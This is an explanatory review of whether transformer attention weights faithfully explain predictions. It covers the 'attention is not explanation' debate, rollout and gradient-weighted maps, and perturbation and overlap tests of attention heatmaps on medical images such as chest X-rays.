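The contributions add up to a class score of 0.17. An attention heatmap would be brightest over the rim of air, as a radiologist would expect, but that patch contributes least. The drain contributes most of the support for the diagnosis. The patch of normal lung correctly counts against a pneumothorax, but the heatmap would show it in a fainter shade of the same colour.

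The last column shows the result of attention masking. When the network leaves a patch out, the other weights grow until they sum to 1 again. Hiding the rim of air raises the score from 0.17 to 0.33, although its contribution was positive, because its value of 0.1 was below the average of 0.17. The effect of hiding a patch depends on how far its value lies from the average, and the same difference, vⱼ − o, appears in Lopardo and colleagues' formula for the gradient.

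### What the weights leave out

Large weights on small values are common in real networks. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) examined BERT, a twelve-layer language model, on 992 text sequences from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT gives remarkably large weights to the marker that separates two passages, though the marker has no meaning of its own. The researchers multiplied each attention weight by the length (norm) of the transformed value vector it scales, and found that the marker added little to the output because its vectors were short. Across the marker's occurrences, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary words. They took this as support for an earlier suggestion that the network puts weight on the marker when there is no useful information to collect.

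Multiplying the attention weight by the length of the value vector corrects for small values, but a length is never negative, and a vector can be long in a direction that does not affect the diagnosis. Suppose the value vector for the rim of air also had a component of 5 at right angles to the class direction. Its weighted length would be about 3.5, by far the largest of the three, but its contribution would still be 0.07.

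Attention weights are never negative, and this causes frequent errors when they are used as explanations. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the part of the input with the largest explanation score and checked whether the network's confidence moved in the direction the score implied. On VQA 2.0, a collection of questions about everyday photographs, removing the most attended part raised the network's confidence, the opposite of what the weight implied, in 40% of cases. When they multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, which can be negative, the direction was wrong in only 6% of cases. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector instead did not help.

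Raw attention still performed fairly well on tests that resemble the deletion curve, and on two of the models it matched or beat the gradient-weighted version. Liu and colleagues suggest that those tests cover so many parts of the input that an error in the top-ranked part barely affects the result. A developer could therefore report a good deletion score for a heatmap whose brightest patch is evidence against the diagnosis.

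The weights also do not depend on which diagnosis the user has asked about. The vector w differs between pneumothorax and an enlarged heart, but it does not appear in the formula for aⱼ. Along the direction for an enlarged heart, our three patches might have values of −1.0, 0.5 and 4.0, which would make their contributions −0.7, 0.1 and 0.4. The rim of air would then be the strongest evidence against the diagnosis, but the heatmap would be the same as for pneumothorax. Gradient-weighted attention does take w into account.

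All this assumes that vⱼ contains only the content of patch j, which is not the case in the final layer of a vision transformer because earlier layers have mixed the embeddings. A weight of 0.7 at the top of the right lung may therefore apply partly to the drain. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that attention also tends to spread out in deeper layers, which makes a prediction harder to trace to particular inputs. Attention rollout is designed to undo the mixing, but it still leaves out the values.

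Each layer also runs several attention steps, called heads, in parallel. The base-size vision transformer has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, so one X-ray produces 144 sets of weights, which a developer has to combine into one map. Lopardo and colleagues point out that averaging over the heads and taking the maximum can produce very different maps.

In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) argue that the pattern of weights can itself carry information that later layers use. For instance, a network might put its weight on one uninformative patch for one diagnosis and on a different uninformative patch for another, and later layers could recover the diagnosis from which patch received the weight. The weights would then affect the output without measuring how important the patches are.

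### "Attention is not explanation"

In 2019 many researchers in natural language processing displayed attention weights as explanations, but few had tested whether the weights explained a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that, for attention weights to count as explanations, they should agree with other measures of importance, and a very different set of weights should produce a different prediction.

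Their main model was a recurrent network, which processes a text in both directions and gives each word an embedding that can reflect the whole text. A single attention step then averages the embeddings. They trained it on film reviews, news articles and other texts, including hospital discharge summaries. For the summaries, the task was to classify whether the patient had diabetes, or whether an anaemia was acute or chronic.

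For the first requirement, they computed a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the attention weights and the gradients. The correlation averaged 0.37 on long film reviews, 0.38 to 0.47 on the diabetes summaries, and only about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. The results were similar when they compared attention with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

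When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the correlations rose sharply, to about 0.65 on the film reviews, 0.68 on diabetes and 0.81 on anaemia. This fits the algebra of Lopardo and colleagues, in which every term of the gradient is proportional to the attention weight, at least for a single step over unmixed inputs. It also suggests that the earlier correlations were low largely because the recurrent network mixes information between words.

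To test the second requirement, they kept the trained network fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, and the output often barely moved, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative film review, the network had put most weight on the word "waste". The search found weights that favoured "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01, where 0 means negative. In their view, highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction would therefore be misleading.

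The diabetes summaries were an exception. For patients whom the network classified as diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words identify diabetes almost by themselves. An X-ray with one small, decisive finding may resemble that case more than a film review does, but this is a guess, because the 2019 experiments used only text.

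Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They checked only whether the weights correctly ranked the embeddings entering the attention step, not the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

Removing the embedding with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in their recurrent models with two levels of attention, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of test documents. They then removed embeddings in ranked order, highest first, until the class changed. Ranking by gradients often required fewer removals than ranking by attention weights. In every model that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking required fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did.

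Serrano and Smith also varied how much the model mixed information between words before the attention step. With a recurrent network, they often had to remove a very large share of the embeddings to change the predicted class. When each embedding contained only a word and its close neighbours, removing far fewer was enough. With no mixing, attention weights ranked the embeddings about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy, unreliable predictor of importance, which is a milder claim than Jain and Wallace's title.

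### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its weights from the input, and the rest of the network has adapted to them. Jain and Wallace had cut that connection and chosen new weights separately for every text. With perhaps 179 words in a review and a single number as the output, it is unsurprising that some other combination gives the same result. That combination need not be one that any trained network would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

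- **Uniform weights.** They trained the same network with every weight fixed at the same value. If it does as well as before, the task doesn't need attention, and altered weights prove little. This was so for both news tasks, which they then dropped.
- **Random seeds.** They trained the network eight times from different starting values to see how much the weights vary anyway. On short film reviews the weights were stable. On summaries of patients without diabetes they varied a lot, so Jain and Wallace's very different weights for those texts were less remarkable than they had seemed.
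- **Weights as a guide.** They gave the frozen weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately, and measured how well it learned the task.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a second network to match the first one's outputs while making its attention weights as different as possible. It minimised the difference in outputs minus λ times the difference in weights, where λ sets the balance between the two aims.

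The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are 1 at best. The last four columns are for the simpler model.

| Task | Recurrent network | Same, uniform weights | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, its own weights | Simple model, recurrent network's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
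| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

On all four tasks, the simple model did better with the recurrent network's weights than with weights it learned itself, so training had put useful information about the words into the network's weights. The adversary's weights were mostly poor guides, except on the anaemia summaries.

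But this test, like ROAR, trains a new model, so it shows which words are useful for the task, not which words the original network used. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves describe the result as a measure of word importance that doesn't depend on the model.

The adversary's results partly support Jain and Wallace. On the diabetes task, it matched the original F1 score of 0.775, while its weights differed from the original ones by an average of 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. A network can therefore score as well with different weights, although these were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should make anyone who hopes to find one true explanation in the weights more cautious.

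Such an adversary counts less clearly against faithfulness, because it is a different network and may rely on different evidence, in which case both maps could be faithful. Jain and Wallace tested the original network with weights it would never compute, while Wiegreffe and Pinter used weights that another network does compute. Neither experiment directly measures whether the original weights faithfully describe the original network, though the removal tests of Serrano and Smith come closer.

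### What survives, and under which definition

Much of the disagreement was about what "explanation" means. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones resolved the conceptual part of the debate, and researchers then turned to testable criteria and to experiments that intervene in the network.

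If an explanation only has to be plausible, the 2019 experiments do not count against attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this too, and add that researchers would have to ask people whether an explanation is plausible, which Jain and Wallace had not done. Under this definition, a second, equally convincing map does not count against the first.

Attention weights also correctly describe one step in the computation, because they are the exact proportions in which a head mixed its value vectors. Wiegreffe and Pinter call this partial transparency, and nobody in the dispute denies it. It can help a developer, for example, to find a head that puts all its weight on the edge of the image.

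Attention weights do not reliably show which regions a diagnosis depended on, although most people read the bright regions of a heatmap that way. The formula itself, the removal tests and the weak correlations, which both sides accept, all show this. Jain and Wallace's requirement that only one set of weights should fit a prediction may be too strict, but the conclusion does not depend on it. The evidence against attention is weakest for a single attention step over unmixed inputs. A vision transformer is very far from that case, so the more favourable results from 2019 do not carry over to it.

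Lopardo and colleagues favor gradient and perturbation methods because these take the last layer into account and can give negative scores. They add that no method has proved entirely satisfactory, and their proofs cover only one layer.

### Changing the weights and changing the values

If attention weights drive the output, changing them in a working network should change what it does. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) tested this on four language models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters. The test added a constant to the score rⱼ of every function word and punctuation mark. Other work had suggested that these tokens are important for carrying context. Attention on those positions rose by 16% to 24%, but two models did not improve, a third possibly got worse, and gains and losses roughly cancelled out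 in the fourth.

This is weak evidence against attention weights. The increase was small in absolute terms (from 0.0113 to 0.0131 per position in one model). Dangal and Shakya confirmed it only for words five positions apart, although they measured the effect on predictions at much longer distances.

Kim, Yoon and Kong (2026), in *Focus Matters*, changed the values instead, in the image encoder of a vision-language model that describes everyday photographs. In the middle layers, where attention is most concentrated, they replaced the value vectors of the least attended quarter of patches with the average for the image. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 45.0% to 30.8%, compared with 39.6% when they replaced randomly chosen patches. Patches that would be almost black on an attention heatmap were therefore affecting the captions. But the weights were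 still informative, because replacing the least attended patches reduced these errors more than replacing random ones, and setting the values of the most attended patches to zero made the captions much less accurate.

*Beyond Attention Maps* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of weights and values in medical images. The study used pairs of scans of the same patient, one taken without a contrast agent (a substance that makes some tissues and lesions stand out) and one with it. The anatomy in the two scans corresponds, but the evidence is easier to see in one. Vision-language models answered questions about liver CT, brain MRI and breast MRI, such as whether a marked region contained a lesion or whether there was one tumour or several.

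They selected questions that a model answered wrongly from the plain scan and correctly from the enhanced one, and compared the two attention maps. Each map shows the attention from the words of the answer to the parts of the image, averaged over heads. On brain and breast MRI, the average cosine similarity between the two maps was 0.69 to 0.74, depending on the model. A clinician who saw both maps would have had little chance of telling which one came with the right answer. A similarity of 0.7 is hard to interpret, because attention weights are never negative and two maps over the same anatomy will overlap to some degree. Comparing it with the similarity between maps from two different patients would help.

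Zhao and colleagues then ran the model on the plain scan, but replaced either the attention weights or the value vectors in all layers of the language model with those from the enhanced scan. They also did the reverse. The table gives the change in accuracy on liver CT, in percentage points.

| Model | What they exchanged | Enhanced into plain | Plain into enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Attention weights | +22.4 | −8.0 |
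| Qwen3-VL | Value vectors | +37.6 | −24.9 |
| MedGemma | Attention weights | +34.8 | −12.3 |
| MedGemma | Value vectors | +57.8 | −32.1 |

Values had a larger effect than weights in every comparison, including those on the brain and breast scans. When Zhao and colleagues added 50% noise to the weights of the plain liver scan, the enhanced values still raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 32.1 points. An attention heatmap does not show the information in the value vectors, so it omits most of what separated right answers from wrong ones in these cases.

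But the weights alone also produced a gain of 22.4 points, more than half the gain from values. This is hard to reconcile with the view that attention is irrelevant to the output.

The selection of cases inflates all these figures. The model had answered every selected question wrongly from the plain scan, so any change to its answers could only raise accuracy. The probability of the correct answer changed much less, by 5.5 points for values and 1.4 for weights in Qwen3-VL, so the model was probably close to answering many of these questions correctly. Zhao and colleagues also ran the exchange on the opposite cases, which the model had answered correctly from the plain scan and wrongly from the enhanced one. Values again had the larger effect, but this time they transferred the error. The enhanced scan's values lowered accuracy on liver CT by 42.7 points, and its weights lowered it by 26.5.

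The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The value vectors hold most of what the model has extracted from the image, so exchanging them in every layer comes close to exchanging the scans. Exchanging the attention weights changes little if the two sets are similar, and they are likely to be similar here because the lesion lies in the same place in both scans. The weights might matter more when the task is to locate a lesion and the model attends to the wrong organ.

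## Attention maps drawn over a single scan

A base-size vision transformer has 144 sets of attention weights, which developers must reduce to one heatmap. They can use only the last layer's weights, multiply the weights through all the layers, or multiply each weight by its gradient for one diagnosis before combining them. People call all three results attention maps, although they can look quite different and some do better in tests than others.

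### Tracing attention back to the patches

The simplest map uses the last layer. The developer takes the classification token's weights on all 197 embeddings, averages them over the twelve heads, drops the token's weight on itself, and arranges the other 196 in a 14 by 14 grid. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray. The smooth outlines in the finished picture come from this enlargement, since each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels.

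By the last layer, the embedding at the top of the right lung also contains content from elsewhere. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Each layer adds the output of its attention step to the embedding that went in. They therefore treat a layer as keeping half of the old embedding and taking the other half from the patches it attends to:

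Aₗ = 0.5Wₗ + 0.5I

R = A₁₂ · A₁₁ · … · A₁

Here Wₗ holds the attention weights of layer l, averaged over the heads, and the identity matrix I represents the half that stays in place. The classification token's row of R is the heatmap. The matrix product sums the strengths of all the paths by which content could have travelled from a patch to the classification token, where a path's strength is the product of the weights along it.

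Suppose that a network has two layers and sees only the rim of air and the drain. In the last layer, the classification token puts 0.7 of its attention on the air, 0.1 on the drain and 0.2 on itself. But in the first layer, the air patch had taken 0.8 of its attention from the drain and 0.2 from itself, the drain had attended only to itself, and the classification token had put 0.4 on each patch. Rollout gives the drain

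0.6 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.31

and the air 0.33. Last-layer attention makes the air look seven times as important as the drain, while rollout rates them about equally.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer language model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and compared the effects with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for last-layer attention. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared the maps with gradients, both correlations were low (0.13 and 0.09). They warn that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. For a given scan, rollout also produces the same map for every diagnosis, as last-layer attention does.

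### Weighting attention by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, objected that rollout can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, so the two add up when they should cancel out. To make the map depend on the class, they compute a relevance score for every attention weight by a form of layer-wise relevance propagation and multiply it by the gradient of the class score. They then set negative products to zero, average over the heads and combine the layers as rollout does.

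A few months later the same researchers simplified the method. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped the relevance scores and used the attention weights themselves:

Āₗ = mean over heads of (∇Aₗ ⊙ Aₗ)⁺

R ← R + Āₗ · R

Here ∇Aₗ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. R starts as the identity matrix and adds each layer's contribution in turn. Gradient attention rollout, the method in the breast MRI experiment, is closely related. Other papers call the 2020 method TransLRP or the Chefer method, and the 2021 method TMME or TransMM. Below, they are called relevance-weighted attention and gradient-weighted attention, respectively.

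For a single attention step, the gradient of the class score with respect to a patch's weight is that patch's value along the class direction. Multiplying the weight by this gradient gives the patch's contribution to the score. In the earlier example with three patches, the products would be 0.07 for the rim of air, 0.40 for the drain and −0.30 for the normal lung, so the map would correctly be brightest over the drain. The normal lung would disappear from the map because its product is negative, so a clinician could not see that anything had counted against the diagnosis. In a network with twelve layers, the products are only approximate contributions because a gradient describes the effect of small changes.

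Chefer and colleagues tested the 2020 method on 50,000 everyday photographs. They hid the highest-ranked pixels first and measured the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better). Relevance-weighted attention scored 17.0%, rollout 20.1%, last-layer attention 24.0% and Grad-CAM 34.1%. A version of their method that used only the last layer scored 18.0%, so most of the improvement over last-layer attention came from the weighting rather than from combining layers.

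### Bright patches in empty background

Attention maps from large vision transformers often have isolated bright spots where the picture is blank. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced them to a small group of patches whose embeddings had an unusually large norm (length). In the largest version of DINOv2, which Meta trained on unlabelled images, about 2% of patch embeddings were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These patches looked almost the same as their neighbours, as patches of plain background do.

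The high-norm embeddings had lost most of their local content. A linear model could tell a patch's position from its embedding in 41.7% of cases for ordinary patches, but in only 22.8% for high-norm ones. But the high-norm embeddings held a great deal of information about the whole image. When Darcet and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise types of aircraft from a single random patch embedding, it was right 79.1% of the time with high-norm patches and 17.1% with ordinary ones. They concluded that the network learns which patches are redundant and reuses them to store information about the whole image.

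An X-ray has many redundant patches, such as the black area beside the patient's shoulder. If the attention map highlights one of them, the network may be collecting information there that came from elsewhere in the image. To a clinician, the network would seem to diagnose a collapsed lung from the air next to the patient. Hiding that patch might change very little, because the network could store the information in another one.

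To remove the spots, Darcet and colleagues add a few extra embeddings, called registers, to the input. Registers don't correspond to any patch, and the network discards them at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but Darcet and colleagues used four. Classification accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. A method that finds objects from the network's patch embeddings scored much higher when DINOv2 had registers (55.4 rather than 35.3 on one benchmark), but slightly lower when OpenCLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, had them. These results show cleaner maps and better localisation, but not whether the maps became more faithful, because they don't come from perturbation tests.

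Adding registers in this way requires retraining the network, which a hospital that has bought a classifier cannot do. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by finding the neurons that create the high-norm embeddings and editing their activations while the network runs. It is less clear how common the problem is among medical classifiers. In DINOv2 only the three largest of six sizes had it, and the original DINO did not, but Darcet and colleagues also found it in two other base-size networks. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares more architectures, but it counts the 2% of embeddings with the highest norms in each model as outliers, so it will find outliers in any network, including one with no separate high-norm group.

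### Perturbation tests on medical classifiers

The first medical comparisons favoured maps that combine attention with gradients. In 2023, Wollek and colleagues compared gradient-weighted attention with Grad-CAM on their pneumothorax classifier. On the largest set of pneumothorax X-rays, removing the highest-ranked patches first gave an area under the confidence curve of 0.04 for gradient-weighted attention and 0.12 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. Removing the lowest-ranked patches first gave 0.67 and 0.37, where higher is better. They replaced the removed patches with patches from an image that the network had classified as having no pneumothorax. This guarantees that the score falls to zero, but a pasted piece of healthy lung may itself be evidence against the diagnosis.

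Three radiologists rated 47% of the gradient-weighted maps useful and 39% of the Grad-CAM maps. When the model had correctly detected a pneumothorax, the ratings were almost equal (52% and 51%). The difference came mainly from cases where the model was wrong (45% against 30%). The radiologists found 86 of 135 pneumothoraces with gradient-weighted maps, only three more than without them, and Grad-CAM did not help.

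Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*, trained a base-size vision transformer to sort chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy. It was right 95.4% of the time. On 300 test images they compared three methods: relevance-weighted attention, rollout, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of hiding whole regions. They removed random sets of pixels and correlated the network's output with the scores each map gave those pixels. The average correlation was 0.16 for relevance-weighted attention, 0.10 for rollout and 0.07 for LIME, so even the best map predicted the network's behaviour poorly. For COVID-19 images, the correlation for relevance-weighted attention was only 0.07.

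Rollout's average of 0.10 may be due to chance. Its maps are not specific to a class, so Komorowski and colleagues took the absolute value of each correlation, which makes the average positive even if the correlations scatter randomly around zero. If a useless map's correlations did so with a standard deviation of 0.125, about the spread they found for LIME, the absolute values would average 0.10.

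They also tried different ways of combining the heads. Averaging them highlighted nearly the whole X-ray. Taking the maximum and discarding the lowest 99% of values left a few small spots. The two maps would give a radiologist very different impressions, but their faithfulness scores were 0.11 and 0.10.

Later results are less favourable to attention. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker found that Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout did equally well on deletion, but Grad-CAM did better on insertion. The strongest combination was Grad-CAM with DINO, a vision transformer that first learns from unlabelled images by matching its outputs for different views of the same image. On 520 images of blood cells, Grad-CAM with DINO scored 0.27 on deletion and 0.75 on insertion, while rollout on the same network scored 0.36 and 0.45.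 On 117 breast ultrasound images, Grad-CAM scored 0.51 and 0.72, and rollout scored 0.60 and 0.62.

Barekatain and Glocker conclude that DINO is the most explainable of their four networks. They suggest weighing this against accuracy, because DINO was the least accurate on blood cells and nine percentage points behind the best network on ultrasound. The data do not fully support this recommendation, because the networks differ in size and design as well as in pretraining, and their deletion scores are hard to compare without a random-order control. Comparing two maps of the same network is sounder, and for DINO this comparison clearly favours Grad-CAM.

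Tests on everyday photographs, by contrast, tend to favour attention-based methods. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) found these methods generally more faithful than the alternatives, especially when they used gradients and several layers. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) kept the heads separate during rollout and retained only the unusually high values in each. On photographs of Mexican buildings, this lowered the deletion score, where lower is better, from 0.345 to 0.323. Adding gradients lowered it to 0.282, compared with 0.414 for Grad-CAM. They measured plausibility separately, by comparing the maps with records of where people had looked. A recent form of relevance propagation beat plain rollout on deletion, 0.315 to 0.345, but matched people's gaze less well.

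### Maps that overlap with the lesion

Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, used the widest range of medical images. They trained base-size vision transformers to detect polyps in the colon, tumours in breast MRI, inflammation of the oesophagus, and abnormalities in bone X-rays. For each task they trained four networks from different starting points: random weights, a network trained on labelled photographs, DINO, and a network that had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures. Medical experts drew boxes around the disease in 50 images per task.

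The table shows the hit rate and the IoU, each averaged over the four networks.

| Task | Hit rate: Grad-CAM | Last-layer attention | Relevance-weighted | IoU: Grad-CAM | Last-layer attention | Relevance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon polyps | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Breast tumours | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Oesophagus | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
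| Bone X-rays | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

Last-layer attention usually had the highest hit rate, meaning that its brightest point fell on the lesion most often. With 50 images per task, a difference of 0.04 in hit rate is only two images. Relevance-weighted attention usually covered the lesion better, and did so for all twelve pretrained networks. Chung and colleagues recommend relevance-weighted attention overall.

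Pretraining changed the attention maps much more than it changed accuracy. On breast MRI, the network pretrained on labelled photographs and the one pretrained with DINO were both right about 79% of the time, but their maps had hit rates of 0.30 and 0.52 respectively. On bone X-rays, however, the DINO network had the lower hit rate, at 0.90 against 0.94.

Overlap doesn't measure faithfulness, and a network's maps can score well on it even when the network is often wrong. For the oesophagus, the network that started from random weights was right only 69% of the time, compared with about 85% for the other three, yet its attention maps had the highest hit rate, 0.98. The boxes in that dataset are large, so a map can hit them easily. Chung and colleagues say that boxes inflate such scores and advise using exact outlines. They also warn that comparing maps with experts' annotations can favour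 the wrong method when a network relies on spurious cues.

In January 2026, Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle, in *Is our attention misplaced?*, reported that rollout maps agreed with radiologists' annotations on 94.7% of pixels in chest X-rays and 97.0% in mammograms, and concluded that the attention was not misplaced. But their measure also counts as agreement every pixel that neither the map nor the radiologist marked. If a lesion covers 5% of an image, a blank map agrees with the radiologist on 95% of it. The chest X-ray network missed 39% of the abnormal cases, so the high agreement doesn't show that it found the disease. The convolutional network's maps agreed less (88.1% on chest X-rays), but Zhu and colleagues made them by occlusion instead of rollout, so the difference may come from the heatmap method.

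### Why Grad-CAM wins in some studies and loses in others

The difference between faithfulness and overlap can't fully explain the conflicting results, because results also conflict among the perturbation tests. Grad-CAM lost by a wide margin in the tests on photographs and pneumothorax, but it did well on blood cells and, in Poolpol and colleagues' test, on breast MRI.

Part of the reason may be that researchers use "Grad-CAM" for different methods when they apply it to a vision transformer. Only the classification token's final embedding reaches the classifier, so the gradient of the class score with respect to the final patch embeddings is zero. Chefer and colleagues avoided this problem by using the last layer's attention weights as the feature maps, and Chung and colleagues followed them. Poolpol and colleagues, and Barekatain and Glocker, instead used the embeddings of a transformer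 layer. Grad-CAM did poorly in the first two studies and well in the other two. The studies also differ in their images, networks and tests, so this is only a likely explanation, but it is worth checking which version of Grad-CAM a study used before accepting its ranking.

The word "attention" also covers different methods. Chung and colleagues used last-layer attention, Komorowski and colleagues used rollout, and Wollek and colleagues weighted attention by gradients. Only the gradient-weighted method draws a map for a particular diagnosis. The "attention-based" maps that do well in perturbation tests are mostly gradient-weighted, so their results do not support showing a clinician raw attention.

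*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026), a thesis from Vienna, improves gradient-weighted attention by adding information about what each patch contains. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, each of which ideally represents one concept. For every patch, the method multiplies the strength of each feature by its gradient for the diagnosis and adds up the products. It uses the total to strengthen or weaken attention to that patch before combining the layers. Using only the features or only their gradients did not improve the maps.

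Šula tested the method on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and photographs. It raised faithfulness correlation by 10% to 43%, and a second score, which measures whether higher-ranked groups of pixels affect the output more, by 10% to 35%. Scores on a deletion-type test improved by 2% to 11%. No score got worse on any dataset. These are relative gains, and the starting point may be low. Komorowski and colleagues measured a faithfulness correlation of 0.16 for a similar method, which a 43% gain would raise to 0.23.

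### Reading attention out of a vision-language model

A vision-language model answers questions in words, so it has no classification token whose weights could serve as a map. Its image encoder turns the X-ray into a grid of embeddings, which is 16 by 16 in MedGemma, Google's open medical model. A language model then processes these 256 embeddings and the words of the question as one sequence. To draw a map, the developer takes the attention weights from the last position before the answer to each image embedding and averages them over heads and a chosen range of layers.

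Such a map has all the weaknesses of a classifier's attention map and some others. The image encoder has already mixed the patches before the language model attends to them. The map does not show the attention that goes to the words of the question. Like a classifier's map, it also leaves out the value vectors, which had the larger effect in the experiment that exchanged weights and values between scans.

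Rollout is especially doubtful in these models. Most of them let each position attend only to earlier ones, so content from early positions has more paths to the answer. Abnar and Zuidema warned that this would bias rollout towards the beginning of the sequence unless corrected. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a model that generates text and found a different distortion, with large artefacts at the last two image patches, possibly for the same reason.

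### The 2026 audit of chest X-ray models

In July 2026, Sadanandan and Behzadan published the most detailed test of these maps so far. They compared the original 4-billion-parameter MedGemma with two fine-tuned versions, one trained in five layers and the other in all 34. The fine-tuning was meant to make the model give the same answer when a question was rephrased. They also tested the radiology model LLaVA-RAD, the general model Qwen3-VL and the chest X-ray model CheXagent. As positive controls, they used two ordinary convolutional classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, with Grad-CAM maps.

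They began with 637 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection in which radiologists have drawn boxes around findings. The original MedGemma's attention overlapped less with the true box (0.037) than with the same box shifted (0.042), a box of random size (0.048) or a box far away (0.052). Results were similar for the fine-tuned versions and other ranges of layers.

They then hid one patch at a time and correlated the effect on the answer with the attention map. The table also shows the shares of the attention and of the occlusion effect that fell inside the radiologist's box.

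| Model | Correlation with occlusion effect | Attention inside the box | Occlusion effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 0.087 | 0.148 |
| MedGemma, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 0.085 | 0.147 |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 0.091 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.066 | 0.005 |

For MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, occluding the patches that received more attention tended to affect the answer slightly less. Only LLaVA-RAD showed a positive correlation between attention and occlusion effect, but it hardly uses the X-ray. It gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was almost no occlusion effect to compare with its attention.

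In MedGemma, the region the radiologist had marked accounted for more of the answer than the attention map suggested, so the map made the model look worse than it was. In Qwen3-VL, by contrast, the marked box received a fifth of the attention but accounted for only 3% of the occlusion effect. Qwen3-VL's maps were nearly uniform, however, so much of that fifth may reflect the size of the boxes.

Other heatmap methods did no better on MedGemma. When Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the maps with the size of each change, ignoring its direction, the correlations were between −0.18 and −0.28 for raw attention, rollout, gradient-weighted attention and integrated gradients. They were near zero for a method related to Grad-CAM and for RISE, which hides random parts of the image.

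The result only partly held on a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, from Vietnam. On 300 questions about its X-rays, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were slightly positive, from 0.053 to 0.061. This is evidence against a general claim that the models attend to the wrong places. But a correlation of −0.1 or +0.06 is so weak that the map gives almost no information about which patches affected the answer.

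On the 643 images with exact outlines from CheXlocalize, no method placed more than 22% of a vision-language model's map inside the radiologist's outline. Rollout did worst among the MedGemma maps, with its brightest point inside the outline in 0.3% of cases, which fits the earlier warnings about it. The brightest point of Qwen3-VL's attention never fell inside the outline. Fine-tuning all of MedGemma's layers made its maps more plausible but not more faithful. It raised the share of cases in which raw attention's brightest point fell inside the outline from 7.2% to 42.9%, but the same version had the most negative correlation with the occlusion effects on PadChest.

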